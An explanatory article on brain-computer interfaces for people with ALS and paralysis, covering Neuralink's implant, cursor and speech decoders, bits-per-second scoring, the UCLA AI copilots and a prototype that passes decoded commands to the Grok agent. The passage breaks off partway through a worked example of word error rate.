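# How Neuralink's implant hands tasks to the Grok agent through a thought wake phrase

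## The implant, the decoder and the computer-using agent

In October 2026 the American company Neuralink published a prototype that lets Kenneth Shock give his computer a task by imagining the words. Shock has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. An implant records his brain activity as he imagines saying "Hey Neuralink" and then the task. Grok, an AI model from Elon Musk's group of companies, then carries out the task on the computer. In the demonstration described in 凤凰网's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026), Grok took control of the screen and went to YouTube.

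Neuralink, which Musk founded in 2016, makes brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), systems that record brain activity and turn it into commands for a device. Michigan Public's *Click, speak, move* describes an earlier BCI from 2004, when a team that included Leigh Hochberg ran wires through the skull of Matt Nagle, a man paralyzed in a stabbing, to connect his brain to a computer. Nagle opened an email by thinking about it. For most of the time since, people have used BCIs to control a cursor, a robotic arm or, more recently, a synthetic voice. The October prototype instead connects the BCI to a second piece of software that determines which buttons to press.

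### What ALS takes away

Voluntary movement starts in the motor cortex, a strip of the brain's surface. Cells there send signals to the brainstem and spinal cord, where other cells pass them to the muscles. ALS kills both groups of cells, called motor neurons, and as they die a person loses the use of the arms and legs and often of the mouth and throat.

In ALS, enough cells survive in the motor cortex that an attempt to move or speak still produces a pattern of activity there, even when no signal reaches the muscles. Every BCI for people with ALS depends on this activity. Memory, language and hearing often survive too, though some patients develop problems with thinking or behaviour.

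BCI users vary widely in how much speech they have left. Casey Harrell was 45 when he joined a BCI trial at the University of California, Davis. According to Yehya, who wrote about the trial for the university, his arms and legs were weak by then, and he could still talk, but so unclearly that other people had to interpret for him. Brad Smith, the first person with ALS to receive a Neuralink implant, could not speak or move his limbs.

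The muscles that move the eyes usually hold out longest, so the standard aid for someone like Smith has been an eye-gaze computer. A camera follows the pupils, and the user types one letter at a time by resting their gaze on a key of an on-screen keyboard until the software accepts it. The camera needs a clear view of the eye. Wexler reports in *1st ALS patient to get Neuralink brain implant finds new voice* that Smith's tracker coped badly with changes of light and worked best in dark rooms, so he could not use it outdoors or under bright lamps. With the implant, he went to one of his children's soccer games and gave a talk at his church. His account is favorable and comes partly from Neuralink's own blog, but the implant does avoid the lighting problem because it doesn't rely on a camera to track his eyes.

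People with spinal injuries have used makeshift tools. Noland Arbaugh, who was paralyzed below the neck in a lake accident in 2016, spent years tapping a screen with a stick in his mouth.

Shock's implant bypasses the damaged pathway and carries the intention to speak by another route, as 江流川 (2026) explains in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*. Shock's vocal cords work no better than before, and none of the other implants repairs any damage either.

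### What the implant records

Neuralink's N1 implant is a wireless, rechargeable device about the size of a quarter that sits in the skull. Its 1,024 electrodes are spread along dozens of threads, each thinner than a human hair. Arbaugh received the first N1 on 28 January 2024 in Phoenix. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how a surgeon cut out a circular piece of bone and a robot, which Neuralink calls R1, then sewed the threads into Arbaugh's motor cortex. A surgeon can't reliably place that many fine threads by hand while avoiding blood vessels.

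When a neuron fires, the voltage around it jumps for about a thousandth of a second. An electrode within roughly a tenth of a millimetre can detect this jump, called a spike. A single electrode may pick up spikes from several neurons, or none. It also picks up a background signal from the many cells too far away to tell apart, which carries information as well.

This need for closeness is why Neuralink puts its threads into the brain. Its competitor Precision Neuroscience instead lays a thin film on the brain's surface, and another, Synchron, threads electrodes through blood vessels without opening the skull. Precision's chief executive, Michael Mager, told NPR that the film is safer and could win regulatory approval more easily. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but a sensor outside the tissue does cause less damage. The trade-off is that it mostly records the blurred sum of many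 cells' activity.

Threads in soft tissue can also move. Neuralink (2024) reported that a number of them retracted from Arbaugh's brain in the weeks after his surgery, leaving him with fewer working electrodes. The company responded by changing the recording software, without operating again. The changed software makes more use of the combined signal from groups of neurons, which is less sensitive to the loss of any one electrode.

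An implant's uses depend heavily on where the surgeon places its threads. Different areas of the motor cortex deal with different parts of the body, so a surgeon targets one area for signals about the hand and another, lower on the same strip, for signals about the lips, tongue and throat. Neuralink has implanted the motor cortex for cursor control, but it has been less specific about where it places the threads for speech. ForkLog's *neuralink patient plays world of warcraft using mind control* relays the company's account of VOICE, the early feasibility trial of speech restoration in which Shock takes part, and says only that the system reads neural activity related to speech.

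The Davis trial shows what that probably involves. In July 2023, surgeons placed four small arrays, with 256 electrodes in total, in Harrell's left precentral gyrus, the ridge of cortex that contains the motor strip. The arrays record the commands that this region still tries to send to the muscles, as the neuroscientist Sergey Stavisky explained in Brown University's *Brain-computer interface allows man with ALS to ‘speak’ again* (2024). Neuralink's threads are a different technology, but this region is the best-tested source of this kind of speech signal.

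The recordings then have to leave the head. Nagle's went out by cable, but the N1 sends them by radio to a phone or computer, which limits how much data it can transmit. Sampling 1,024 electrodes 20,000 times a second, a normal rate for catching spikes, produces about 205 million bits a second at ten bits per sample. Low-energy Bluetooth, the usual link for small battery-powered gadgets, carries two million at most. Mager describes the same bottleneck across the industry and says that companies are working on ways to reduce or compress the data. The obvious way is to detect spikes on the implant's chip and transmit only when and where they occurred, or how many there were. This discards the exact shape of the voltage trace, which most decoders don't need.

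### What a decoder learns

A computer can't act on spike counts alone, so software called a decoder translates the recorded brain activity into cursor movement, sounds or words. Engineers build a decoder by training a model on stretches of brain activity, each paired with what the person was trying to do at that moment. The engineers know what the person was trying to do because they assigned the task, such as following a dot as it slides to the right or trying to say a sentence shown on the screen.

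The simplest version fits on one line. Chop the recording into short slices, say a fiftieth of a second each, and count the spikes on every electrode in each slice. Call the list of counts in slice *t* x(t), and the cursor velocity the user was aiming for v(t). Training looks for a table of weights W and a constant b for which

v(t) ≈ W · x(t) + b

holds as closely as possible over the whole session, usually by making the sum of the squared errors small. After that the instructed dot can go. New counts come in and the formula supplies the velocity.

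An example with two neurons shows why this works. Suppose one fires 40 times a second when the user tries to push right and 10 times a second when they try to push left, and the other does the opposite. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives +30 for right, −30 for left, and a value near zero for staying still. Real neurons are far noisier and respond to several things at once, so it helps to use hundreds of them.

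Speech needs a bigger model because the output is a sequence of phonemes, the distinct sounds that make up words, instead of two numbers. The training principle is the same. Neuralink's engineers had Shock say sentences aloud, then mouth them silently, then only imagine them, according to Particle.news' *Neuralink Shows Brain Implant Turning Thought Into Spoken Words for ALS Patient*. The order makes sense because audible speech, even when slurred, shows when each sound began. With an imagined sentence, the engineers know what Shock was asked to think but have to estimate the timing.

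A trained decoder's weights also fit less well over time, because brain activity changes over days and weeks and the electrodes may shift. Smith has a tool for correcting the drift of his cursor. In remarks that Wexler quotes, he joked that monkeys, on which companies test implants first, "cannot explain how the cursor drifts." This matters because each training pair includes an intention, and only a human volunteer can tell the engineers when they have got the intention wrong.

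Neuralink has marketed all this as "telepathy", which overstates what the implant can do. Its threads reach only a few millimetres of cortex that deal with movement, while memories and opinions involve much of the rest of the brain. The decoder is limited further to the kind of output its engineers trained it to produce, so a cursor decoder running while the user thinks about breakfast will still give a velocity, probably one close to zero. Smith's case shows how closely the signal is tied to movement. He first tried to steer by thinking about moving his arms and hands, which worked poorly, and then found that thinking about moving his tongue and jaw worked better.

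"Neuralink does not read my deepest thoughts or words I think about," he said. That is a fair description of his implant. The part about words no longer holds for Shock's, because Neuralink trained his decoder partly on sentences that he only imagined. Words said in the head produce some activity in the brain areas that would be used to speak them. A speech decoder can therefore read only from areas that control movement and still pick up something most people would call a thought.

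### How an agent uses a computer

Until recently, decoded words went to a screen or a voice synthesiser, and whoever read or heard them decided what to do. In the October prototype, they go to an agent, an AI model that carries out a task in steps, here by operating a computer. The agent clicks or presses a key, checks the result and chooses its next action, whereas a chatbot replies with text.

The cycle runs like this. The instruction arrives as text. A program around the model captures the current state of the computer, either as a screenshot or as the list of buttons, links and text fields that browsers and operating systems already keep for blind users' screen readers. The model receives the instruction, this view and a record of its earlier steps, and puts out a single action, such as "click here" or "type this". The program carries the action out and captures a fresh view. In symbols,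 the action at step *t* is

a(t) = M(g, o(t), h(t))

where M is the model, g the goal, o(t) what is on the screen and h(t) the history so far. The loop stops when the model judges the task complete, when it needs to ask the user something, or when it hits a limit on the number of steps.

Screenshots work with almost any program, but the model has to find the right button in the image and may miss it. The list of controls is exact where it exists, but many programs maintain it poorly. Some agents send commands directly to an application whenever they can, instead of using the screen.

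Suppose the instruction is "find a video about pruning roses". The agent chooses each action based on what is on the screen. It opens the browser, goes to YouTube, types "pruning roses" in the search box and clicks the first result. An advert then starts playing. A fixed script would stop here and report success, but the agent compares the new screen with the goal, identifies the video as a car advert, waits for the skip button and presses it. It finishes only when the rose video starts.

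The user supplied six words and the agent supplied everything else, including the choice of video. According to 凤凰网, a person steering a cursor with an older implant has to make dozens or hundreds of small movements and watch every one, while a person with an agent issues a single sentence. The weak point in the loop is that the same model that chose the action also checks whether it worked. If it misreads the screen, it will carry on from the wrong place.

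### Who has the implant

Very few people have the implant. Neuralink had implanted one person in January 2024 and counted 12 by September 2025. Reuters reported 21 participants in trials worldwide on 28 January 2026. Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* quotes a company announcement from 25 November 2026 that gives the figure as "30+ participants". The number has clearly grown, but the exact total is uncertain because all of these figures come from Neuralink, which has sometimes counted people who have received the implant and sometimes people enrolled in a trial.

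Neuralink is testing the implant in several small studies. PRIME, the company's trial of device control for people with paralysis, planned for about five participants at sites in Arizona and Florida, and sister trials followed in Canada and Britain. VOICE started on 3 October 2025 with room for six people, according to the registry entry in Clinical Trials Finder's *VOICE*. It is open to adults who have lost their speech to ALS, a spinal cord injury or a stroke. Early feasibility studies like these mainly test whether a device is safe and whether the design is worth pursuing, and they are too small to show much about how well it would work for other people.

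The November announcement was that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed Neuralink to begin the next stage, a pivotal trial called LINK. A pivotal trial is meant to produce the evidence a company needs before it can ask to sell a device. The FDA has approved only the trial, though headlines such as Dent's (2026) *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* are easy to misread. The implant remains investigational, so doctors cannot prescribe it, and even if LINK succeeds, Neuralink could not sell it without a further FDA decision.

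People with ALS may be eligible for LINK. Neuralink did not say how many people it would enrol, or give the study's length or end date. The announcement Silverman quotes does not mention decoded speech or an AI agent.

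## Steering a cursor by implant, and the first help from AI

Neuralink first used its implant for cursor control. The user supplies every movement and click, and the software only translates brain signals into commands. By 2025, AI had begun to take over part of the work. A chatbot wrote replies for one Neuralink user to approve, and a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) built software that helped move the cursor.

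### From an imagined movement to a click

Suppose the user wants to open an icon on the right of the screen. They imagine moving a hand to the right, or try to move it, and neurons in the motor cortex change how often they fire. The decoder turns each slice's spike counts into a velocity, v(t), and the computer works out where the cursor goes next:

p(t + 1) = p(t) + v(t) · Δt

Here p is the cursor's position and Δt is the length of a slice. If a slice lasts a fiftieth of a second, a velocity of 10 centimetres a second moves the cursor two millimetres. Fifty such steps a second look like smooth motion.

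The decoded velocity jitters, because neurons fire irregularly even when the intention is steady. Many decoders therefore blend each new estimate with the previous one:

u(t) = a · u(t − 1) + (1 − a) · v(t)

The cursor then moves at the blended velocity u. With a set to 0.9, a new estimate counts for a tenth of the result, so the cursor is steady but takes about a seventh of a second to get halfway to a new speed. A lower value makes the cursor respond faster but less steadily. The Kalman filter, a standard tool in the field, does the same kind of blending and sets the balance according to how noisy the signals are. Neuralink has published little about its own decoder, which may work differently.

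The user corrects the decoder's errors as the cursor moves. If the decoder adds an upward drift of one centimetre a second, the cursor would be three centimetres off after three seconds, enough to miss most buttons. But the user sees the drift almost at once and imagines pushing down a little. This constant correction makes even a mediocre decoder usable, though the user has to watch the cursor all the way to the target.

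Once the cursor reaches the icon, the user still has to select it. The simplest way is to hold the cursor over it for a fixed time, but this slows down every selection and causes accidental ones when the user pauses to read. The alternative is a second decoder, which uses the same recordings to estimate the probability that the user is making a particular movement, such as pressing a finger down. The computer clicks when that probability stays above a threshold for several slices. Raising the threshold reduces stray clicks but makes the user repeat the movement more often. The two decoders can also interfere with each other, because trying to click changes some of the spike counts that steer the cursor.

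Noland Arbaugh, the first recipient, could make separate left and right clicks by May 2024, according to Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024). He could also hit targets about as small as the smallest buttons on a laptop screen. For Alex, the second recipient, Neuralink worked on assigning different intended movements to the left, right and middle buttons. Alex wanted to use design software, which needs zooming, panning and dragging as well as clicking, so Neuralink added a small panel to his screen that changes what the cursor does.

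### Keeping the decoder in tune

When a decoder's weights go out of date and the cursor starts to drift or lag, the usual remedy is to recalibrate. The user follows a set of assigned targets again, and the software fits new weights to the fresh recordings.

A method called ReFIT gets more out of these sessions by assuming that the user was aiming straight at the target the whole time. If the target lay to the right and the cursor moved up and to the right, the software relabels that moment as "right" and trains on the corrected version. This requires the target's location, which the software usually doesn't have while someone is browsing the web, so users have had to stop what they were doing to calibrate.

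In October 2026 Neuralink reported a way to reduce calibration. It had trained a model on 50,000 hours of brain recordings with no labels showing what the user intended. Models of this kind usually learn by filling in stretches of the recording that engineers have hidden. The decoder then works from the model's summary of the spike counts, which is steadier than the noisy counts themselves. According to the company's first results, relayed in iXBT.com's *Курсор научился «телепортироваться»* (2026), decoders stayed usable for weeks instead of days, and some participants went from ten minutes of calibration a day to ten minutes a week. Neuralink did not claim the same saving for everyone, and it has not yet reached its stated goal of eliminating calibration.

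### Scoring a cursor in bits per second

To compare one user or decoder with another, researchers use a grid. One square lights up, the user moves the cursor there and selects it, and another lights up. The score is in bits per second, a measure of how much choice the user conveys each second. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so picking one of eight equally likely squares conveys three bits. The usual formula is

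bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − incorrect selections) / seconds

where N is the number of squares. The formula comes from typing. On an on-screen keyboard, one key has to be the delete key, which leaves N − 1 for writing. Each wrong letter also costs a further press to remove it, so the formula subtracts errors from correct selections.

On a grid of 30 by 30, or 900 squares, a user who makes 60 net correct selections in a minute scores about 9.8 bits per second. That is the logarithm of 899 to base 2, about 9.81, multiplied by one net correct selection per second. A user who selects 70 squares correctly and 10 wrongly in that minute gets the same score. On a grid of 36 squares, the same pace would give only 5.1 bits per second, although the squares would be larger and easier to hit.

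Neuralink says it calculates its scores from a grid task, but its 2024 update gives no formula. Some researchers use N in place of N − 1, but for 900 squares the difference is less than two thousandths of a bit. The way Neuralink counts clicks could matter more, because it has also shown a version of the task with several kinds of click. If every square can call for either a left or a right click, there are twice as many possible choices, and counting them that way adds one bit to each selection. At one selection a second, the score would rise from 9.8 to 10.8 bits per second even though the cursor moved no faster.

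### Arbaugh's threads

Before Neuralink, the best-known scores came from a 2017 Stanford University study of three volunteers with wired implants, who reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* gives those figures. Arbaugh scored 4.6 in his first research session in early 2024, a result Neuralink called a world record, and later reached 8.0. By then he was trying to beat the company's engineers, who scored about 10 with a mouse.

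He also practised a great deal, spending up to eight hours in research sessions on weekdays. In one week he used the implant for 69 hours, about half of them for his own purposes. He could play chess or Civilization VI while lying in bed. The mouth-held stick he had used before worked only when he was sitting up, and a caregiver had to put it in place.

About a month after the operation, the cursor began to fail. Arbaugh told Scientific American in *What It’s like to Live with a Brain Chip* that he first thought it was a software fault. Neuralink's engineers then told him that 85 percent of the threads had moved out of position. Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient* puts the loss at around 870 of the 1,024 electrodes, which would have left about 150 working. Arbaugh asked whether surgeons could remove, repair or replace the implant. The medical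 team wanted to avoid another brain operation and learn more first.

The effect is visible in Neuralink's chart of his best daily scores, which climbed from about 4 bits per second to 8 and then fell to about 2. After the company changed the recording software and improved the decoder and on-screen interface, his scores recovered to around 8. In June 2024, on the 133rd day after surgery, he reached 9.51 with about 15 percent of the electrodes active, according to the fan site ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*.

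Neuralink made all these changes together while Arbaugh was also gaining practice, so it's unclear how much each change contributed to the recovery. But the recovery does show that a cursor can run on far fewer electrodes than the implant has. A cursor decoder only has to produce two numbers, horizontal and vertical speed, and a hundred or so good signals can be enough for that.

The trouble began in February, but Neuralink did not describe it publicly until May, and apparently only after The Wall Street Journal had asked about it, as Popular Science reported in *Neuralink admits patient’s brain implant is partially ‘retracted’*. The company gave no cause in that first account.

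Neuralink tried to prevent thread retraction in its second operation, in July 2024, when Alex received his implant. The surgeons took steps to reduce the movement of his brain during the procedure and to leave a smaller gap between the implant and the brain's surface. A month later, Neuralink's second *PRIME Study Progress Update* reported no retraction, but according to Popular Science, only 39 percent of his electrodes worked. Both reports can be true, because a thread may stay in place and still have electrodes with no active neuron close enough to detect.

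Alex was moving a cursor within five minutes of first connecting the implant to his computer. Within hours he had beaten the best score he had reached with any other aid. On the second day he used design software for the first time and made a mount for the implant's charger, which he then had 3D printed. He also played the shooting game Counter-Strike using both the implant and a mouth-operated joystick. With the joystick alone, he had to switch between walking and aiming. Using the implant to aim let him do both at once.

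### Faster than a mouse?

By January 2026 Neuralink was comparing its users with able-bodied people. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), which summarises a company post, says that able-bodied people typically score 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse and that several participants had passed that range. One of them, Nick, scored more than 10 within his first week. In October the company announced a record of 11.32, which it said was higher than most able-bodied people score.

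These scores come only from Neuralink's own measurements, and the comparison with mouse users favours its users in some ways. The company publishes its best users' best results, which may follow many hours of practice on this one task. The 8 to 10 for mouse users is a typical range, and few of them will have practised clicking on a grid. Still, the implant scores now overlap with the mouse range, whereas the Stanford volunteers' scores in 2017 were far below it.

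On the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2024, Elon Musk spoke of reaching 100 bits per second, then a thousand, and perhaps a million within five years. More than two years later, the record is 11.32 bits per second. The task itself partly explains the gap. On a grid of 900 squares, 100 bits per second would take about ten correct selections every second, which is faster than a person can look at a new square and react to it. Reaching that rate would require a different task, in which the user conveys more with each intention than a position on the screen.

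Scores like these also omit much of what users care about. Tesla North reports that Sebastian, a 23-year-old medical student, uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day to study and annotate research papers. He may care more that the cursor still works in the evening than that it is slightly faster than a mouse.

### Typing with fingers that don't move

Typing with a cursor is slow. At one letter a second, a user types 60 characters, or about 12 words, a minute. Most of that time is spent moving the cursor between keys, while a typist using ten fingers hardly has to move.

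Neuralink responded by decoding imagined finger movements. Participants imagine typing, the software maps each finger movement to a key, and some have reached 40 words a minute, according to Tesla North. The speed is hard to judge because Tesla North gives no error rate, and users can type faster if they accept more mistakes.

Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a trial outside Neuralink in which two people, one with advanced ALS and one with a spinal cord injury, typed at home by trying to move their fingers as if on an ordinary keyboard. The faster of them reached 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute. The word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number the user intended, was 1.6 percent, about as accurate as ordinary typing. Calibrating the system took as few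 as 30 practice sentences.

Part of the accuracy came from software that does not model the brain. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, the paper behind the Brown account, reports that a 5-gram language model improved the decoded sentences. Such a model estimates how likely a word is from the four before it. If the finger decoder can't distinguish "I would like a cup of tea" from "I would like a cup of tra", because E and R are next to each other on the keyboard, the language model selects "tea". It adds information the user never sent, about what people usually write. Users plainly want this when it corrects a typing slip, but it is less clear that they do as the software fills in more of the message.

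### Grok writes, Smith approves

Brad Smith, who has ALS, went much further in 2025, using Grok to draft some of his replies to questions on X, Musk's social network. He had introduced himself with the words "I am typing this with my brain" before his use of Grok became known. Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* reported this and credited the story to MIT Technology Review.

Smith still used the implant to move a cursor and click. Grok produced text but did not operate his computer, and Smith chose what to use and post.

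Measuring in bits shows how much of the writing had shifted from Smith to Grok. If Grok offers four drafts of a 200-character reply and Smith clicks on one, his choice conveys two bits. Writing the same reply himself would convey around 200 bits, using a common estimate of about one bit per character for English, which is low because much of a sentence is predictable from what comes before. If he gives Grok no instructions, nearly all the detail in the reply comes from the model, though more of it comes from him if he first types a few words about what he wants to say.

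Smith told MIT Technology Review that he had used AI for the drafting and was responsible for the content. There is a good case for that view, since people still hold politicians responsible for speeches written by speechwriters, and executives for letters drafted by assistants. Smith could read each draft and refuse it. He also has a much better reason than most people to want help, because every letter he types takes effort.

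That effort also makes his approval harder to interpret. Someone who types easily will fix a draft that is slightly off, but Smith had to steer a cursor back to the keyboard and pick out letters, so he was more likely to send a draft that was only close to what he meant. Eran Klein, a neurologist at the University of Washington who studies the ethics of brain implants, made a related point when he told MIT Technology Review that "there is a trade-off between speed and accuracy." Accuracy here means how closely the words match what the person wanted to say. A word error rate can't measure that, because every word in Grok's draft may be spelled correctly and still not be what Smith would have written.

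Readers separately complained that someone who sees "I am typing this with my brain" will assume the sentences after it are the writer's own. Smith was also answering questions about Musk's implant, on Musk's network, with help from Musk's AI. When such a reply praises the implant, a reader can't tell whether the praise came from Smith or from the model. Saying which replies Grok had drafted would have resolved most of this and barely slowed Smith down.

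### The UCLA copilots

Grok helped Smith with the words but not with moving the cursor. Jonathan Kao's laboratory at UCLA tried an AI that shares control of the movement. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) call this program a copilot in *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*. They reason that most movements have a goal, and that a computer screen or a table offers only a few plausible goals at any moment, so software that can guess the user's goal can help them reach it.

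Participants in the experiment had no implant and instead wore a cap that records electroencephalography (EEG), the faint electrical activity that reaches the scalp. EEG avoids surgery, but the skull blurs the signal so badly that cursor control is usually poor, which leaves the copilot plenty of room to help. Three participants had no disability. The fourth had a spinal cord injury that left him unable to move his legs but spared his arms, so he did not need a BCI to use a computer.

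The decoder had to tell only four actions apart. The paralysed man moved the cursor left or right by trying to move the leg on that side, up by trying to move both legs, and down by keeping still. The other three participants used their hands and feet. A neural network extracted features from the EEG, and a Kalman filter turned these into a smooth cursor velocity and kept adjusting as the signals drifted.

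Lee and colleagues had to make sure they were decoding intentions rather than eye movements. Eye movements produce strong electrical signals at the scalp, and people look where they want the cursor to go, so a decoder could seem to read the brain while actually following the eyes. In one training task, the words "left leg" might therefore appear at the upper right of the screen, and the correct action moved the cursor there. Over many trials, where a person looked did not predict which action they were attempting. The team then tried to predict the target's position from the features the network had learned. They got 8 percent right, below the 12.5 percent expected from guessing among eight positions, so the decoder was probably not relying on eye movements.

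The cursor task had eight targets in a circle around the centre of the screen. Each was 2.3 centimetres across, and the participant had to hold the cursor on the right one for half a second. The copilot estimated the probability that each target was the one the participant wanted, using the cursor's position and the decoded velocities but not the EEG itself. Each target then pulled on the cursor in proportion to its probability. The team trained the copilot by trial and error in a simulation, rewarding it for moving towards the correct target, so it needed no long recording sessions with people.

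With the copilot, the three participants without a disability hit targets 2.3 times as fast. The first version of the paper gave a factor of 4.3 for the paralysed man, but the published abstract, which Special Education Today reproduces, gives 3.9.

The copilot saved time by helping the cursor settle on the target after first touching it. Participants typically spent 4.74 seconds getting the cursor to stay on the target without help, and 0.05 seconds with it. The copilot made no statistically significant difference to how long the cursor took to first touch the target. The person still moved the cursor to the target, while the copilot handled the fine control, which is the part that a blurred signal makes hardest.

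The second task used a robot arm, four coloured blocks and four crosses on a table. A camera and an object-recognition model located the blocks and crosses. The participant steered the arm. When it came within about an inch of a block, the copilot picked the block up, and when it came that close to a cross, the copilot put the block down. Without the copilot, the participant had to hold the arm still over the right spot to trigger each grasp or release.

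The supplement to the published paper, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), lists the results of a test in which each trial asked for one particular block on one particular cross:

| Participant | Successes without copilot | Successes with copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| First participant without a disability | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
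| Second | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Third | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

Everyone did much better with AI assistance, though the paralysed man still failed on more than two thirds of his assisted attempts. In a longer test, he had to move all four blocks in a set order and could go back to correct mistakes. He ended with 93 percent of the blocks in the right place and typically took about six and a half minutes (392 seconds), while the others took a little over two minutes. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) says that he could not complete the arm task without AI. The supplement gives unassisted results only for the single-block test, but he failed all 32 of those trials, so it is very unlikely that he could have moved four blocks in a row.

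The copilot also made mistakes. In some of the man's early trials, it acted only on the object that scored highest on a mix of distance and direction. Twice this rule stopped the arm from placing a block on a cross it had already reached, and once the arm picked up the wrong block. He had steered adequately each time, and needed 5 to 18 seconds to correct the error. Lee and colleagues also warn that sharing control can take autonomy away from users and frustrate them.

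An outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain called the study a preliminary proof of concept, which is fair for four participants. Two other people with paralysed legs took part for only one day because their EEG changed too little when they tried to move. The cursor copilot also had an easy task, because it only had to choose among nine known points, the eight targets and the centre. A real web page can have hundreds of links, some of them touching. If the user wants something that isn't on the list of goals, such as a blank spot in a drawing, the copilot can't help and should leave the cursor alone.

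Neuralink has since moved in this direction with its own cursor. iXBT.com describes results from October 2026 that include a pointer that jumps straight to the intended target, so the user doesn't have to guide it across the screen. Like the UCLA copilot, the pointer depends on a guess about the destination, but the user can't check or correct that guess until the cursor lands. If it lands in the wrong place, the user has to make another jump or steer a little, and nothing on the computer changes until they click.

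## Turning attempted and imagined speech into text

Casey Harrell, the man with ALS in the University of California, Davis trial, typed 6.3 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse. People who can speak talk at about 160 words a minute. A speech BCI closes part of that gap by decoding the commands that the brain still sends to the mouth and throat. An agent can take the decoded text as its instruction, so a decoding error can end up in the task.

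### From brain activity to sounds

A speech BCI reads signals related more to movement than to meaning. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) describes work with a woman with ALS who could still make sounds but not intelligible words. Two of her four electrode arrays were in area 6v, part of the precentral gyrus. From one second of activity there, a simple classifier identified which of 33 face and mouth movements she was attempting with 92 percent accuracy. Its accuracy was 94 percent for 50 words and 62 percent for 39 single phonemes. The other two arrays were in part of Broca's area, which textbooks have long linked to speech production, but the classifier's accuracy with their signals was below 12 percent.

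Each array was only 3.2 millimetres square, yet each picked up intermixed signals for the jaw, larynx, lips and tongue. A surgeon therefore doesn't need to cover the whole mouth region to get usable speech. Because the signals encode movement, sounds made in similar ways look similar in the recording. B and P both begin with closed lips, so a decoder confuses them more often than it confuses B and S.

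Harrell's current decoder is one of the best documented. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*. Every 20 milliseconds, it takes two numbers from each of his 256 electrodes: the number of spikes and the power of the signal at the frequencies where spikes occur. A neural network uses these numbers to produce 41 probabilities every 80 milliseconds. Thirty-nine are for the phonemes of American English, one is for silence, and one is for a "blank", which means no new sound belongs at this step.

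The phrase "pay my bills" has eight phonemes, roughly p-ay-m-y-b-i-l-z. At 56 words a minute, Harrell's average, it lasts about 3.2 seconds, so the network makes 40 sets of predictions for eight phonemes. The software merges repeats and then drops the blanks, so a run such as "p, p, blank, ay, ay, blank, m" becomes "p-ay-m".

The blank also gets around a problem in training. Nobody can say exactly when a person who makes no intelligible sound began each phoneme. The training method, called connectionist temporal classification, doesn't ask. It adds up the probability of every possible timing that would give the right sounds in the right order:

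P(phrase) = sum over all timings of (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₄₀)

Here p₁ is the probability that the network gave, at the first step, to the label that a particular timing puts there, and so on up to p₄₀ at the fortieth step. Training adjusts the network to increase this sum for the sentence the person was asked to say. Training this way helps even more when the person only imagines speaking.

### How the language model chooses words

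Suppose that at the start of the last word the network gives P a probability of 0.60, B 0.35 and M 0.05. Going by the sounds alone, the phrase would come out as "pay my pills". A language model corrects this as it does typing slips, by favouring words that are likely after "pay my". With made-up but reasonable numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Last word | Match with the decoded sounds | Likelihood after "pay my" | Product |
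|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 0.60 | 0.0001 | 0.00006 |
| bills | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.007 |
| mills | 0.05 | 0.00001 | 0.0000005 |

"Bills" wins by a factor of more than a hundred, even though the brain signal favoured "pills". Real decoders score whole sentences in this way, usually by adding logarithms:

score = log(match with the sounds) + α · log(likelihood of the words)

The constant α sets how much weight the language model gets. A high value corrects more errors but also overrides the user more often when they want to say something unusual. If the phrase had been "count my bills", the language model would have been little help, since people count pills too, and the decoder would probably have shown "count my pills".

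The software tracks many candidate sentences at once and shows the current best one, so a word on the screen can change as later words arrive. In Harrell's system, words appear about a fifth of a second after he tries to say them. When he finishes, larger language models rescore the candidates. This typically takes 1.8 seconds with the newest version of the decoder, or a little over five seconds for sentences of 20 words or more.

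An agent like Grok can work from text alone, but the text can also go to a speech synthesiser trained on recordings of the user from before the illness. The cloned voice only reads out the text, so a wrong word sounds no less certain than a right one. Some laboratories skip the text and turn brain activity directly into sound, which could preserve tone and emphasis, as *Brain2Speech-Net* (2026) explains.

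Willett and colleagues' scores give some idea of how much of the result comes from the brain and how much from the language model. When the woman could use any of 125,000 words, the network got 19.7 percent of phonemes wrong and the system got 23.8 percent of words wrong. When the team restricted her to 50 words, phoneme errors rose slightly to 21.4 percent, but word errors fell to 9.1 percent because the software had fewer words to choose from. Later the team ran the large-vocabulary recordings through a better language model and cut word errors to 17.4 percent without changing the phonemes.

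*Brain2Speech-Net* notes that much of the recent progress on a shared benchmark for brain-to-text decoding also came from language modelling rather than from extracting more from the neural signal. Still, the signal carries a good deal of information on its own. Khanday, Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*, used no external language model and got about three quarters of the letters right. Their system's most common mistake was misplacing the gaps between words, which a language model is good at correcting.

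### Counting the errors

Researchers score speech decoders by word error rate, as they do brain-controlled typing. Suppose the user means to say "tell my sister that I will be home by six", which is ten words, and the screen shows "tell my sister I will be at home by sick". One word is missing ("that"), one is extra ("at") and one is wrong ("sick" for "six"):

word error rate = (1 wrong + 1 missing + 1 added) / 10 intended = 30 percent

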